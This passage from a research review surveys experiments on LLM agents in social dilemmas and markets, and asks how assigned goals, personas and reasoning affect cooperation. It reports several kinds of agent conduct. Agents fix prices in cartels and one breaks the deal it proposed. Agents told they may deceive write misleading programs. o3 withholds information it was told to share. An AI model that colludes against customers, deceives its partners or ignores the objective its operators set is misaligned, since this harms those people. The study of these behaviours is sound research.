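A good fit also doesn't prove that a model worked through the payoffs. GPT-5.4 Mini came closest to people in the game with the equal split, with an error of about 0.1, but it had less than a 23% chance of correctly answering all six comprehension questions about who receives how many points. It may have associated a prosocial description with letting the game continue, without calculating what anyone would earn. The models' own answers to the SVO test did not predict their default play, so the method's success depends on the profile in the prompt, not on a preference the model already had.

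### Personality traits

Some researchers describe a player by general personality instead of attitude to payoffs. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in Large Language Model agents*, Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026) used the Big Five, a standard set of traits in psychology (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 fill in a personality questionnaire, then play the prisoner's dilemma against five simple programs. Each model played with no profile, with its own average scores as a profile, and with one score at a time changed to the minimum of 1 or the maximum of 5. The game had ten announced rounds and payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

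Agreeableness had by far the largest effect in all three models. When agreeableness was set to 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated with any partner. Changing the other four traits made little difference, apart from a weaker effect of extraversion in GPT-3.5.

The wording of the profiles explains much of this. The prompt translated an agreeableness of 1 into "strongly prioritizing self-interest" and an agreeableness of 5 into "highly cooperative and trusting". None of the other descriptions mentioned other people's interests. The prompt also called the two moves "Cooperate" and "Defect", so a model could follow the profile by matching words. The experiment varied an assigned motive under the name of a trait, so it is weak evidence that personality in any broader sense affects play.

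Never cooperating, as the two models did at the lowest score, is also a poor way to pursue self-interest. Against tit-for-tat, always defecting earns 14 points over the ten rounds, while cooperating until the last round and then defecting earns 32. The prompt stated that the objective was to collect as many points as possible in the long run, but the profile also described the player as "highly competitive". As in the six-round game, both strategies beat tit-for-tat by the same margin, so a purely competitive player could choose either. The models' play therefore fits the competitive part of the description better than the selfish part.

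GPT-5 came closer to intelligent selfishness when it had no profile. It often cooperated with a cooperative partner for nine rounds and defected in the tenth. When Sakai and colleagues gave it its own personality scores, which included high agreeableness, it cooperated with such partners almost 100% of the time and gave up the extra points from defecting in the last round. It still rarely cooperated with a partner that always defected.

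GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o had nearly the same agreeableness scores, so they received the same description of that trait, a sentence about being cooperative and trusting. They became more cooperative even towards partners that always defected or moved at random, and earned less as a result. Such a sentence also made GPT-5 more cooperative, but more selectively, even though its reasoning effort was set to the minimum.

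### Characters that can communicate

Programmed partners make results easy to interpret, but an agent in use may meet another agent that has its own motive and may be able to talk to it. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) paired two copies of the same model and gave each a cooperative or selfish personality that the other could not see. They used GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5, Mistral Large and DeepSeek-V3. The four games ranged from the prisoner's dilemma to the harmony game, where a player scores higher by cooperating, whatever the other does.

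In some of the 26,880 games the agents could not communicate, and in others they exchanged messages in English. In a third arrangement, each agent had to send ten numbers, with no agreed meaning, to the other. Two controls also used numbers. In one, the agents wrote them without being told to communicate, and in the other, a random number generator supplied them. The researchers ran each of the three arrangements that used numbers in both decimal and hexadecimal, which made eight conditions.

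Structured messages changed the payoffs in most games and for most models, but not in a consistent direction. They tended to reduce cooperation in pairs with at least one selfish agent, though the size and even the direction of this effect depended on the model. In single-round games, an agent's move varied with the numbers that agents had written but not with numbers from the random generator, so the effect did not come merely from having digits in the prompt. The cooperation rate of two selfish agents that cannot communicate may be a poor guide to what they do when they can. One weakness of the design is that the same agent always wrote first, so the second could read its message before replying.

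An agent's character also affects how people play with it. People usually cooperate less with machines than with other people, which researchers call the machine penalty. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Overcome the Machine Penalty When Acting Fairly but Not When Acting Selfishly or Altruistically*, studied this penalty with 1,152 participants, who could exchange messages with their partners. The researchers designed a selfish agent that pursued only its own interest, a cooperative agent that aimed to help the human, and a fair agent that balanced its own interest against the common interest, with slightly more weight on its own.

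People cooperated most with the fair agents, about as often as with other humans, even when they knew they were dealing with a machine. They cooperated less with the selfish and cooperative agents. All three kinds reached agreements to cooperate, and the fair agents sometimes broke theirs, but only the fair agents gave people the impression that cooperating was the normal thing to do. A self-interested person has nothing to lose by defecting against a partner that will cooperate anyway, which may help explain why people cooperated less with the fully cooperative agents.

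## Agents told to maximise their own score or profit

The prompts in *CoopEval* include an instruction to maximise total points. Tewolde and colleagues write that modern language models "default to defective actions" in single-round social dilemmas, but this result describes agents given a selfish goal. The assigned motive is easy to overlook because the word "default" suggests that nobody gave the models a goal.

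### Defection in single games, cooperation under new rules

Tewolde and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. The models played the prisoner's dilemma, the simultaneous trust game, a three-player public goods game with a multiplier of 1.5, and the traveler's dilemma. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, each player receives that many points. If they differ, the player who named the lower number receives that number plus 2, and the other receives it minus 2. The pair scores most when both name 5, but each player gains by naming one less than the other, and this undercutting ends at 2.

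In single-round play, every model except GPT-4o defected in all four games, in most cases 100% of the time. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated about half the time, but only about 20% of the time in the public goods game. Some of this cooperation was not generosity, since in some replies GPT-4o correctly identified the action that always gives a higher payoff, then submitted a random mixture of actions to "stay unpredictable". Trust or the welfare of the group appeared in the written reasoning of only a few replies, all from Gemini with reasoning.

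In the rest of the experiment, the researchers kept the basic game and the sentence stating this objective, but added one of several rules that make cooperation worthwhile. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earn more than average become more common and the others die out.

| Added rule | Average payoff, all six models equally common | Average payoff after selection |
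|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| New partner each round, with a record of the partner's past and of its earlier partners' past | 0.23 | not calculated |
| New partner each round, with a record of the partner's past only | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Same partner every round | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

A mediator is a program that moves for any player who delegates the decision to it. Its plan is public and can depend on how many players delegate. For example, in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the mediator might cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does. If both delegate, each gets 2 points. If one delegates and the other defects, each gets 1. Because the mediator defects for a player who delegates alone, delegating never earns less than defecting, and it earns a point more when the other player also delegates.

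A contract changes the payoffs. Suppose both players sign an agreement that anyone who defects pays the other 2 points. Against a cooperator, defecting now brings 3 − 2 = 1 point, while cooperating brings 2. Against a defector, cooperating brings 0 + 2 = 2 points, while defecting brings 1 because the two payments cancel out. A model following the selfish instruction should therefore sign the contract, since it expects 2 points with it and 1 without it, and then cooperate. Consistent with this, the models most often justified cooperating by citing their own payoff and the best reply to what others would rationally do.

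The models designed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them. A single good proposal was often enough, and in all but two games, at least one proposal won everyone's approval between 70% and 90% of the time. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the winning mediator, which explains most of the gap between mediators and contracts. The gap disappears after selection eliminates those models.

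Repeating the game produced cooperation less reliably. Repetition makes cooperation possible for selfish players but doesn't guarantee it. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round of the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, which gave their partners a reason to defect too. Cooperation was even rarer when partners changed every round. In that setting, the models cooperated more when Tewolde and colleagues lowered the chance of another round. This is hard to explain by self-interest, because a selfish agent has less reason to protect its reputation if the game is likely to end soon.

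### Selfish cooperation between similar agents

A selfish agent may also cooperate in a single round, without a contract or mediator, if it believes the other player thinks as it does. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told models how similar they were to the other player, from 0% to 100%, before they played a single-round prisoner's dilemma.

An agent might read a similarity of *p* as the probability that the other player will make the same choice. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperating earns 2 points with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, for an average of 2*p*. Defecting earns 1 point with probability *p* and 3 otherwise, for an average of 3 − 2*p*, so cooperating is better when *p* is above 75%. If the agent instead assumes that a player who doesn't think like it will always defect, defecting earns 1 point in either case and the threshold falls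 to 50%. Kundu and colleagues report that the models that treated the similarity score as a probability most often made this second assumption.

Philosophers disagree about whether such a calculation makes sense. Under evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the action it would be most glad to learn it had chosen, so it may count its own cooperation as evidence that a similar agent will cooperate. Under causal decision theory, an agent should consider only the effects of its action. One player's choice does not cause the other's, so a selfish agent should defect even against an exact copy of itself. Two agents with the same selfish objective can therefore make opposite choices if they follow different decision theories.

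The models responded differently to similarity. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B all defected at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%, and cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level and tended to reason that the other agent was a separate decision-maker it could not influence. GPT-4o mixed the two actions throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70% when similarity was 80%, but the model returned to full defection as similarity rose further, which neither theory predicts.

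In the reasons the models wrote, their own payoff was an important consideration for every model at every level, while the players' total welfare was mostly absent. Arguments that similar agents will choose alike became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of replies. Kundu and colleagues conclude that much of the cooperation came from models judging it the best way to serve their selfish objective.

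Other results suggest that some models were reacting to the word "similarity" as well as calculating. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even when the prompt said only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini and Claude responded to scores that the researchers had generated at random. Some models cooperated much less when the same information was presented as a measure of difference. With only ten replies per setting, the exact rates are uncertain, but a change from no cooperation to full cooperation is too large to be chance.

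### Three objectives for agents that write programs

Unlike these two experiments, *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) varies the objective itself, using a single model, Kimi-K2. In an open-source game, players submit computer programs instead of moves, and each program can read the other's code before it acts. One group of agents had to maximise its score, a second had to do so without deceiving or exploiting the other player, and a third could use deception wherever it helped.

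The agents wrote programs to play a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins of two colours. A player gains a point by collecting a coin of its own colour and loses 2 points when the other player takes one. Each program played ten rounds, after which the agents saw the results and wrote new programs. This cycle ran ten times, and the researchers repeated the experiment ten times for every pairing of objectives.

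The objective changed the programs. Agents with the cooperative objective mostly wrote defences against exploitation and sometimes copied the other player's strategy. Agents with the deceptive objective made the most attempts to exploit weaknesses and were the only ones that used feints, meaning code designed to mislead, more than rarely. Agents told only to maximise their score mixed attack and defence. Only 9.9% of the programs written after the first cycle showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program. However, GPT-4o classified the programs using each agent's description of its strategy as well as the code, so it could have labelled a program a feint because the agent described a plan to deceive, even if the program misled no one.

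The effect on scores was smaller. Agents of all three kinds did best when their partner had the cooperative objective, and the other two kinds exploited that partner only moderately. Agents permitted to deceive did not substantially outscore their opponents. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the agents moved towards short programs resembling tit-for-tat, which are hard to exploit and work well for any of the three objectives.

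Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average scores to simulate which kind of agent would spread. In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximisers replaced the other two kinds from every starting mixture. In the prisoner's dilemma, an all-cooperative population and an all-deceptive population were both stable. All three objectives included maximising the score, so the comparison measures the effect of adding restrictions and permissions to a selfish goal, not the effect of the selfish goal itself.

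### Free-riding by reasoning models

Two studies from 2025 are the usual evidence that models behave more selfishly when they reason. Both compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Neither study stated an objective, so the reasoning models' more selfish behaviour can't be explained by their being better at getting a high score when the prompt asks for one.

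The prompts in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) give the payoff of each option, state that "preferable strategies, trust level, and future interaction" are uncertain, and ask for a choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player starts with 100 points and can keep them or give them to the other player, who receives double. The payoffs are 100 times those in *CoopEval*'s prisoner's dilemma. Each model played each game 100 times, and the table shows the results when models answered without reasoning first.

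| Model pair | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in the public goods game | Average share given in the dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95% / 16% | 96% / 20% | 50% / 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96% / 3% | 100% / 2% | 47% / 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 3% / 0% | 23% / 0% | 49% / 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without / with extended thinking | 100% / 96% | 99% / 93% | 41% / 32% |

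The two models in a pair may differ in more than reasoning, so Li and Shirado also tested GPT-4o with and without added reasoning. In the public goods game, it cooperated 96% of the time when it answered directly and 33% when it had to write fifteen steps of reasoning first. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and choose again lowered cooperation by about 58%.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a longer public goods game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, with 20 tokens each per round and a multiplier of 1.6. At the start of every round, each agent joined one of two groups. In one group, members could pay to reward or punish each other after seeing the contributions. The researchers deliberately gave the agents no goal, but the prompts still contained hints. Each agent saw its cumulative payoff and past rank, and one prompt included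 the instruction to "reason deeply about the best strategy".

Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average, and GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 contributed between 13.7 and 14.9. None of these four models ever contributed 5 tokens or fewer, the study's definition of free-riding. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4 tokens on average and free-rode in 69% of its decisions. o1-preview contributed 9.2 tokens on average and free-rode in 51%.

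In the dictator game, the reasoning models gave away less in all four pairs, by 8 to 21 percentage points. Better strategy cannot explain this, because the game has no strategy, so the result gives some support to the simplest interpretation, that reasoning makes models selfish. But the reasoning models were not purely selfish. DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, yet it gave away 28 of its 100 points in the dictator game. In 59 of 100 trials of another of Li and Shirado's games, o1 gave up 6 points to punish someone who had taken points from a third player. A purely selfish agent would have kept its points in both cases. An agent with some concern for others can still defect in this prisoner's dilemma, because cooperating is justified only when the weight on the other player's payoff is above 0.5.

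The other interpretation is that reasoning makes models better at pursuing an objective. The prompts contained none, so the model would have to supply one, and there is direct evidence that this happened. In one trial, GPT-4o's five steps began with clarifying the objective and ended with "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest", though nothing in the prompt had told it to protect its own interest. A game with points may suggest that aim to any model that reasons about the task, perhaps because textbooks analyse such games by assuming that players pursue their own interest.

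*CoopEval* allows a rough check of whether reasoning matters mainly because it supplies a selfish goal. If it does, models given that goal should defect even without reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash did so when Tewolde and colleagues required it to answer without explanation. They suggest it may instead have defected because developers now train all models on text produced by earlier reasoning models. GPT-4o played the same game in both studies, apart from the scale of the payoffs. It cooperated 95% of the time with no stated objective, but only about half the time in *CoopEval*, which told it to maximise its points. The difference is in the expected direction, but *CoopEval* also asked GPT-4o to reason first and give probabilities, so the stated objective may not explain all of it.

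Other results fit neither interpretation well. DeepSeek-V3 almost always defected in the prisoner's dilemma without reasoning, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always cooperated when it did use reasoning. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues raised o3-mini's reasoning effort from low to medium to high, its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens. The share of free-riding decisions went from 7% to zero to 30%, although the high setting had only one run.

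The reasoning models also earned less than GPT-4o in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, where full cooperation pays each agent 52 tokens per round and universal free-riding pays 40. GPT-4o averaged 48.1 tokens, o1-mini 39.8 and o3-mini on high effort 37.0. Averages could fall below 40 only because agents paid to punish each other. Low earnings do not prove that an agent chose badly, since an agent surrounded by free-riders has little to gain by contributing. Li and Shirado separated individual from group effects by comparing mixed groups with groups of a single model. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o. But groups made up only of o1 earned 740 points on average over ten rounds, compared with 3,932 for groups made up only of GPT-4o.

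The reasoning models' free-riding also varied with the prompt's wording. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues rewrote their game as a community project and report that the main pattern held. But they now asked agents to consider what was best "for yourself and potentially for the community's overall success", and o1-mini's free-riding fell from 69% to 46%. This was a single run, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but a drop is what one would expect if the model had been supplying a goal that the original prompt left out.

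Training can have a similar effect without any change in reasoning. *COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven families of small open models at successive stages of training. Copies of each model played each other for 200 rounds. They were told to maximise their long-run points and that there was a 99% chance of another round. In a three-player version of the prisoner's dilemma, models that had only been through initial training on text cooperated about 54% of the time when they could see the last 40 rounds. This fell to between 13% and 16%, depending on the payoffs, after training on examples of good answers, and to between 9% and 12% after a further stage of training.

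The trained models also earned fewer points on average, although the prompt told them to maximise points. With a 99% chance of another round, even selfish players have good reason to keep cooperation going, so defection was a poor way to follow the instruction. The untrained models' cooperation rate stayed between 53% and 54% however much a gift benefited the other players. A model that paid little attention to the payoffs would behave the same way, so their higher rate is not clear evidence of a kinder motive.

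These experiments suggest that when a prompt leaves the goal open, reasoning often leads a model to adopt its own score as the goal and makes it somewhat less generous. This is a narrower claim than "reasoning makes models selfish". Reasoning does not reliably make the model good at maximising its score over many rounds. If reasoning merely helped models pursue the stated goal, it should also help them cooperate under a group objective, which experiments can test directly.

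### Profit goals in markets

Cooperation helps all the players in the games so far, but when the players are competing sellers, it can harm people outside the game. Two shops do better if both charge high prices than if they fight a price war, though each can gain for a while by undercutting the other. This is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation means higher prices for customers. Tewolde and colleagues warn that methods that help agents cooperate risk enabling this kind of collusion.

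A seller trying to maximise profit may do better by colluding or by competing, depending on how its rivals react. Undercutting them is profitable if they are slow to respond, but keeping prices high is more profitable if they would quickly follow a cut. Economists studied this problem before language models could set prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) cites 2020 work by Calvano and colleagues in which simple learning programs learned by trial and error to set prices above the competitive level.

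In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, results updated August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had language models set prices in markets with few sellers. The agents quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude. The researchers found that concern about starting a price war was one cause. They found the same tendency in auctions.

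Small, seemingly innocuous changes to the prompt's wording substantially changed how far prices rose above the competitive level. One possible reason is that a profit goal allows both high and low prices, so a phrase that draws attention to rivals' reactions or to sales volume may push an agent towards one or the other. Regulators therefore could not rely only on banning instructions to collude, and inspecting a prompt may not show them how the agent will set prices.

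Agents that can exchange messages may collude openly. *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, a post on an online forum, describes simulated auctions with three buyers and three sellers over eight rounds. All the models tested used the messages to agree on minimum prices. The post interprets this as intentional collusion, but agreeing on prices is also a sensible way for sellers to pursue a profit goal if the rules don't forbid it.

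The safety-testing company Andon Labs has studied longer competition in a simulated vending-machine business. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that an agent runs the business for a simulated year, ordering stock, negotiating with suppliers, setting prices and paying daily fees. The main score is the average of five runs. According to Futurism, Claude Opus 4.6 started with $500 and finished with just over $8,000 on average, while Gemini 3 Pro finished with just under $5,500. In a separate mode, where several agents ran machines at the same location, Claude formed a cartel to fix prices. Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs*, a page that tracks news about the company, reports without giving counts that the later Claude Fable 5 formed such cartels in most runs but performed worse overall.

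A newer vending simulation had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 compete on a busy San Francisco street. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the agents could email each other under pseudonyms and began coordinating prices once they learned they would be competing. According to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. After the others agreed, Sol lowered its own price to $2.14.

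The agreed price left a profit of 65 cents a bottle, and Sol's cut reduced that to 64 cents. Sol's sales had to rise by only about 1.6% to make up for this, and customers choosing between neighbouring machines could easily provide that increase. Proposing the agreement and breaking it were both sensible ways to raise profit, at least until the rivals noticed, and they had most of a year left to respond. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, so breaking the agreement did not win Sol the competition. The reports do not show whether it lowered Sol's profit, because that would require runs in which Sol kept its word.

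## Agents told to maximise the group's result

In a prisoner's dilemma, even an agent told to maximise the group's total must accept a lower payoff for itself to cooperate. If it defects, its own payoff may still be influencing the choice. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) removes this conflict by using a game in which helping does not reduce the helper's payoff. Although every agent was instructed to cooperate, some models achieved less than a fifth of what the group could have earned.

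### A game in which helping is free

Ten copies of one model work for a fictional company for 20 rounds. The researchers divide 100 pieces of information, such as "Q4 sales data", among the agents and give each agent two tasks at a time. Each task requires four specific pieces. An agent that holds all four can submit the task, which earns $10,000, and then receives a new one. A public directory lists who holds what, and an agent can send as many requests and answers as it likes on its turn. Sending a piece copies it, so the sender loses nothing.

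The prompt instructs each agent to cooperate with the others towards the goal of "maximizing the system's overall revenue". Sharing does not directly change the sender's payoff and can only raise the recipient's, so any weight above 0 on the recipient's payoff in the weighted sum justifies it. An agent that follows the instruction should therefore share whatever others ask for, while a selfish agent gains nothing directly from either sharing or withholding. The instruction requires sharing but the agent's own payoff does not reward it, a mismatch that Yadav and colleagues call the instruction-utility gap.

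The upper bound comes from a simple program that requests every missing piece, answers every request truthfully and submits each task as soon as it can. Collecting the pieces and submitting takes two rounds, so ten agents with two tasks each should finish about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks over ten of these two-round cycles. The program averaged 204 because pieces spread during the game, so agents more often already hold the ones they need.

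Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many tasks as the program, o3-mini 50%, and the more capable o3 only 17%. Across the eight models, output had a correlation of 0.16 with the score on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so this is weak evidence that capability makes no difference in general. But the gap between o3 and o3-mini shows that a more capable model can do much worse at following a group objective, even when the best strategy is obvious.

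### Separating unwillingness from inability

A group can fail because its agents don't share, or because they don't ask for what they need or don't submit finished work. To tell these causes apart, the researchers had software take over one side of the exchange at a time.

In one version, the software requests every missing piece from every agent that holds it, each round. The agents only decide whether to send pieces and when to submit tasks, so a low score suggests that they are withholding pieces. In the other version, the software truthfully answers every request, and the agents only decide what to request and when to submit, so a low score suggests a lack of skill.

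| Model | Normal game | Requests automated | Sharing automated | Requests answered in the normal game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% | 108% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% | 88% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 70% | 75% | 52% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% | 66% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | 60% |
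| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% | 77% |

The middle three columns give tasks completed as a share of the ceiling. The last column can exceed 100% because some agents sent pieces that nobody had requested.

When the software did the sharing, o3 rose from 17% to 95%, so it was able to request pieces and submit tasks. When the software made the requests, o3 stayed at 15%, so the problem was its sharing rather than too few requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the opposite pattern, reaching 86% when it only had to share and submit, but 26% when it had to make the requests itself.

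The results for o3-mini are harder to interpret. Yadav and colleagues class it as unwilling because of its 17% result when software sent the requests, but in the normal game it answered 95% of requests and completed half of the possible tasks. Agents should not do worse when they no longer have to send requests themselves. The software sends a request to every holder in every round, so the agents may have received far more messages, and o3-mini may have coped badly with them.

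Withholding doesn't explain all of o3's low score either. GPT-5-mini answered a smaller share of requests than o3 but completed more than twice as many tasks. One difference is that o3 submitted only 45% of the tasks that were ready, by the study's measure, compared with 95% for GPT-5-mini. (The measure probably counts a waiting task more than once, because each agent has only two tasks at a time and so can leave few unsubmitted at the end.) Every delay costs the agent revenue, so a selfish or competitive agent would have no reason to wait. When the software did the sharing, o3 submitted every task that was ready, so it was evidently able to do so.

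### What the agents wrote

Each agent had to write "private thoughts" along with its actions. The researchers searched 8,807 of these for phrases such as "withhold", "bargaining chip" and "secure what I need first". They left out vaguer phrases about waiting for replies because these can be innocent. The phrases they searched for appeared in 39.3% of o3's thoughts, 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's and none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. o3's thoughts also contained 27 trade and negotiation words per thousand, compared with about 1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

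Yadav and colleagues conclude that the models that withheld information did so deliberately and had not misunderstood the objective. One o3 agent wrote that a piece of information "will be a great bargaining chip". A Gemini 2.5 Pro agent planned to answer two requests first "to build goodwill".

The thoughts agree with the decomposition for o3 but not for o3-mini, where only 0.1% of thoughts contained the phrases. The thoughts may not come from the same games as the main results, because o3-mini averaged 27 tasks per game in this analysis and 103 in the main experiment. The search also counted every use of "leverage", including any plan to leverage the directory, but this is unlikely to explain the gap between 39.3% and zero. Separately, a model's written reasoning may not explain its moves at all.

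### Three remedies

The researchers then tried three changes to the game. One added instructions to the prompt telling agents to request everything they needed, send what others requested, and submit as soon as they could. Another paid the sender $1,000 for each piece shared, a tenth of what a task earns. The last hid the other agents' revenues and the public system messages, and removed the agent's record of its own earlier thoughts. The table gives the average number of tasks completed, out of a maximum of 204.

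| Model | No change | Explicit procedure | Bonus for sharing | Less information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 165 | 163 | 162 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 126 | 112 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 123 | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 | 137 | 118 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 157 | 137 | 117 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 75 | 68 | 64 |
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 19 | 14 | 25 |

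According to Yadav and colleagues, the procedure helps models that lack skill, and the bonus helps models that are unwilling to share. The results for o3 fit this account, since the bonus nearly tripled its output. GPT-5-mini fits less well, because the decomposition classes it as unwilling, yet it gained more from the procedure than from the bonus. The procedure tells agents to send what others request, so it may have clarified for GPT-5-mini what cooperating meant in this game.

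Much of o3's improvement also seems to have come from submitting tasks faster. With the procedure, it answered about the same share of requests as before (57%, compared with 60%) but submitted 73% of ready tasks, up from 45%. With the bonus, it answered 69% of requests and submitted 77% of ready tasks.

### A competing motive or a habit of bargaining

Yadav and colleagues describe some of the withholding as sabotage and say it suggests competitive objectives. A competitive agent gives the others' payoffs a negative weight, so it should withhold information even when sharing is free. It should often withhold even with the bonus. The sender receives $1,000, but a piece is worth $2,500 on average to the recipient, because a task needs four pieces and earns $10,000. An agent that wanted only to stay ahead of the recipient would still refuse. The large effect of the bonus on o3 therefore counts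 against a strongly competitive motive, although offering a bonus also signals to the agent that sharing is wanted.

Hiding the other agents' revenues raised o3's output only from 34 to 42 tasks, which is within the margin of error, and the share of requests that o3 answered fell to 51%. The effect should have been large if rivalry were the main cause. GPT-5-mini improved by about half, but the change also removed its earlier thoughts, so either hiding the revenues or removing the thoughts could have caused the improvement.

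The other possibility is that some models treat the game as a market because it resembles one. The prompt places the agent in a company, measures success in dollars and shows a board with every agent's revenue, although the researchers say that the environment has no financial framing. The prompt also labels the number attached to each piece of information as its "value". That number is just the content the sender has to pass on, but the o3 agent that planned to use a piece as a bargaining chip noted that it had a "value" of 100, as if that were its price.

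The agents are never told that a sender keeps a copy of what it sends. Their instructions describe a command "to transfer" information, which could mean giving it up. One o3 agent planned to wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need". If sending a piece did remove it, an agent could keep the pieces it needed for its own tasks and still be trying to maximise the group's total. An attentive agent could have noticed that pieces it had sent stayed on its own list. A prompt stating that senders keep a copy would be a simple way to test how much of the withholding came from a misunderstanding.

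Bargaining can also sustain itself once it begins, because in every later round an agent rereads such messages alongside its own earlier thoughts. In a sample prompt from round 12, the message history includes "What can you offer in exchange?" and the public channel includes "Will trade generously!". Among agents that help only those who help them, even a selfish agent has a reason to bargain, so withholding is less pointless than it seems from the payoff rules alone.

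GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1 answered essentially all requests in ten-round games, but only 55% and 67% in twenty-round games. This is some evidence against a fixed desire to see others fail, which should have reduced sharing in the short games too. The drop fits better with a habit that builds up over the message history, or with difficulty handling a longer prompt.

The prompt is not solely responsible, because Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 received the same instructions and mostly shared. The models differ in how readily they start to bargain. For o3, a learned habit of bargaining, perhaps combined with a misunderstanding of what sending does, explains the evidence better than a wish to beat the other agents. Whatever the cause, the instruction to maximise the group's result did not reliably control o3's behaviour.

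### Group goals and fixed habits in newer models

These eight models all date from 2025 or earlier. Studies from 2026 have found other ways groups with a common goal can fail.

Agents can fail at a shared task even when they are willing to cooperate. In *Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026), which tested GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-mini, a single agent with all the information almost finished a set of building tasks. When the information came from other agents' descriptions, progress averaged only 10% to 16%. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) measures the same kind of gap between one fully informed agent and a pair that must combine what they know, and reports that better prompts only partly close it. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark in which groups of agents often chose the wrong answer although they collectively had enough information to find the right one. This held across 15 models, and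 stronger reasoning did not reliably help. A low group score is therefore weak evidence of a selfish motive unless the experiment separates willingness to share from skill, as Yadav and colleagues tried to do.

Training may improve information sharing where prompts are not enough. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) gives each agent part of a table of ratings and has the team discuss which option is best. A program with access to the whole table scores the messages and each agent's private answer, and these scores are used to update the model. Because the training rewards sharing, agents might not need a bonus in every later task.

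Irrelevant details in a prompt can also disrupt a group. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) asked groups of 9 to 25 agents to agree on a leader or on whom to remove. The agents ran on up to five families of open models, and none had a private goal or anything to gain from favouring its own family. When the prompt named each agent's family, the agents tended to agree with others with the same label, and the success rate fell from 96% to 81%. They split the same way when the researchers shuffled the names or replaced them with colours. The games have no correct answer, so the agents may have used the labels as a cue for whom to agree with. If so, the agents failed to coordinate even though they all accepted the group's goal.

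Habits can also make agents cooperate when cooperation helps nobody. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, gave six players 40 units each and let them contribute to a common pool over ten rounds. If the pool missed its target of 120 units, a catastrophe destroyed everyone's remaining units with a stated probability. If the players split the target equally, each keeps 20 units. If nobody contributes and the risk is 10%, each keeps 36 on average, so both a selfish agent and one that cares about the group should contribute nothing. Contributing is better for the group only when the risk exceeds 50%.

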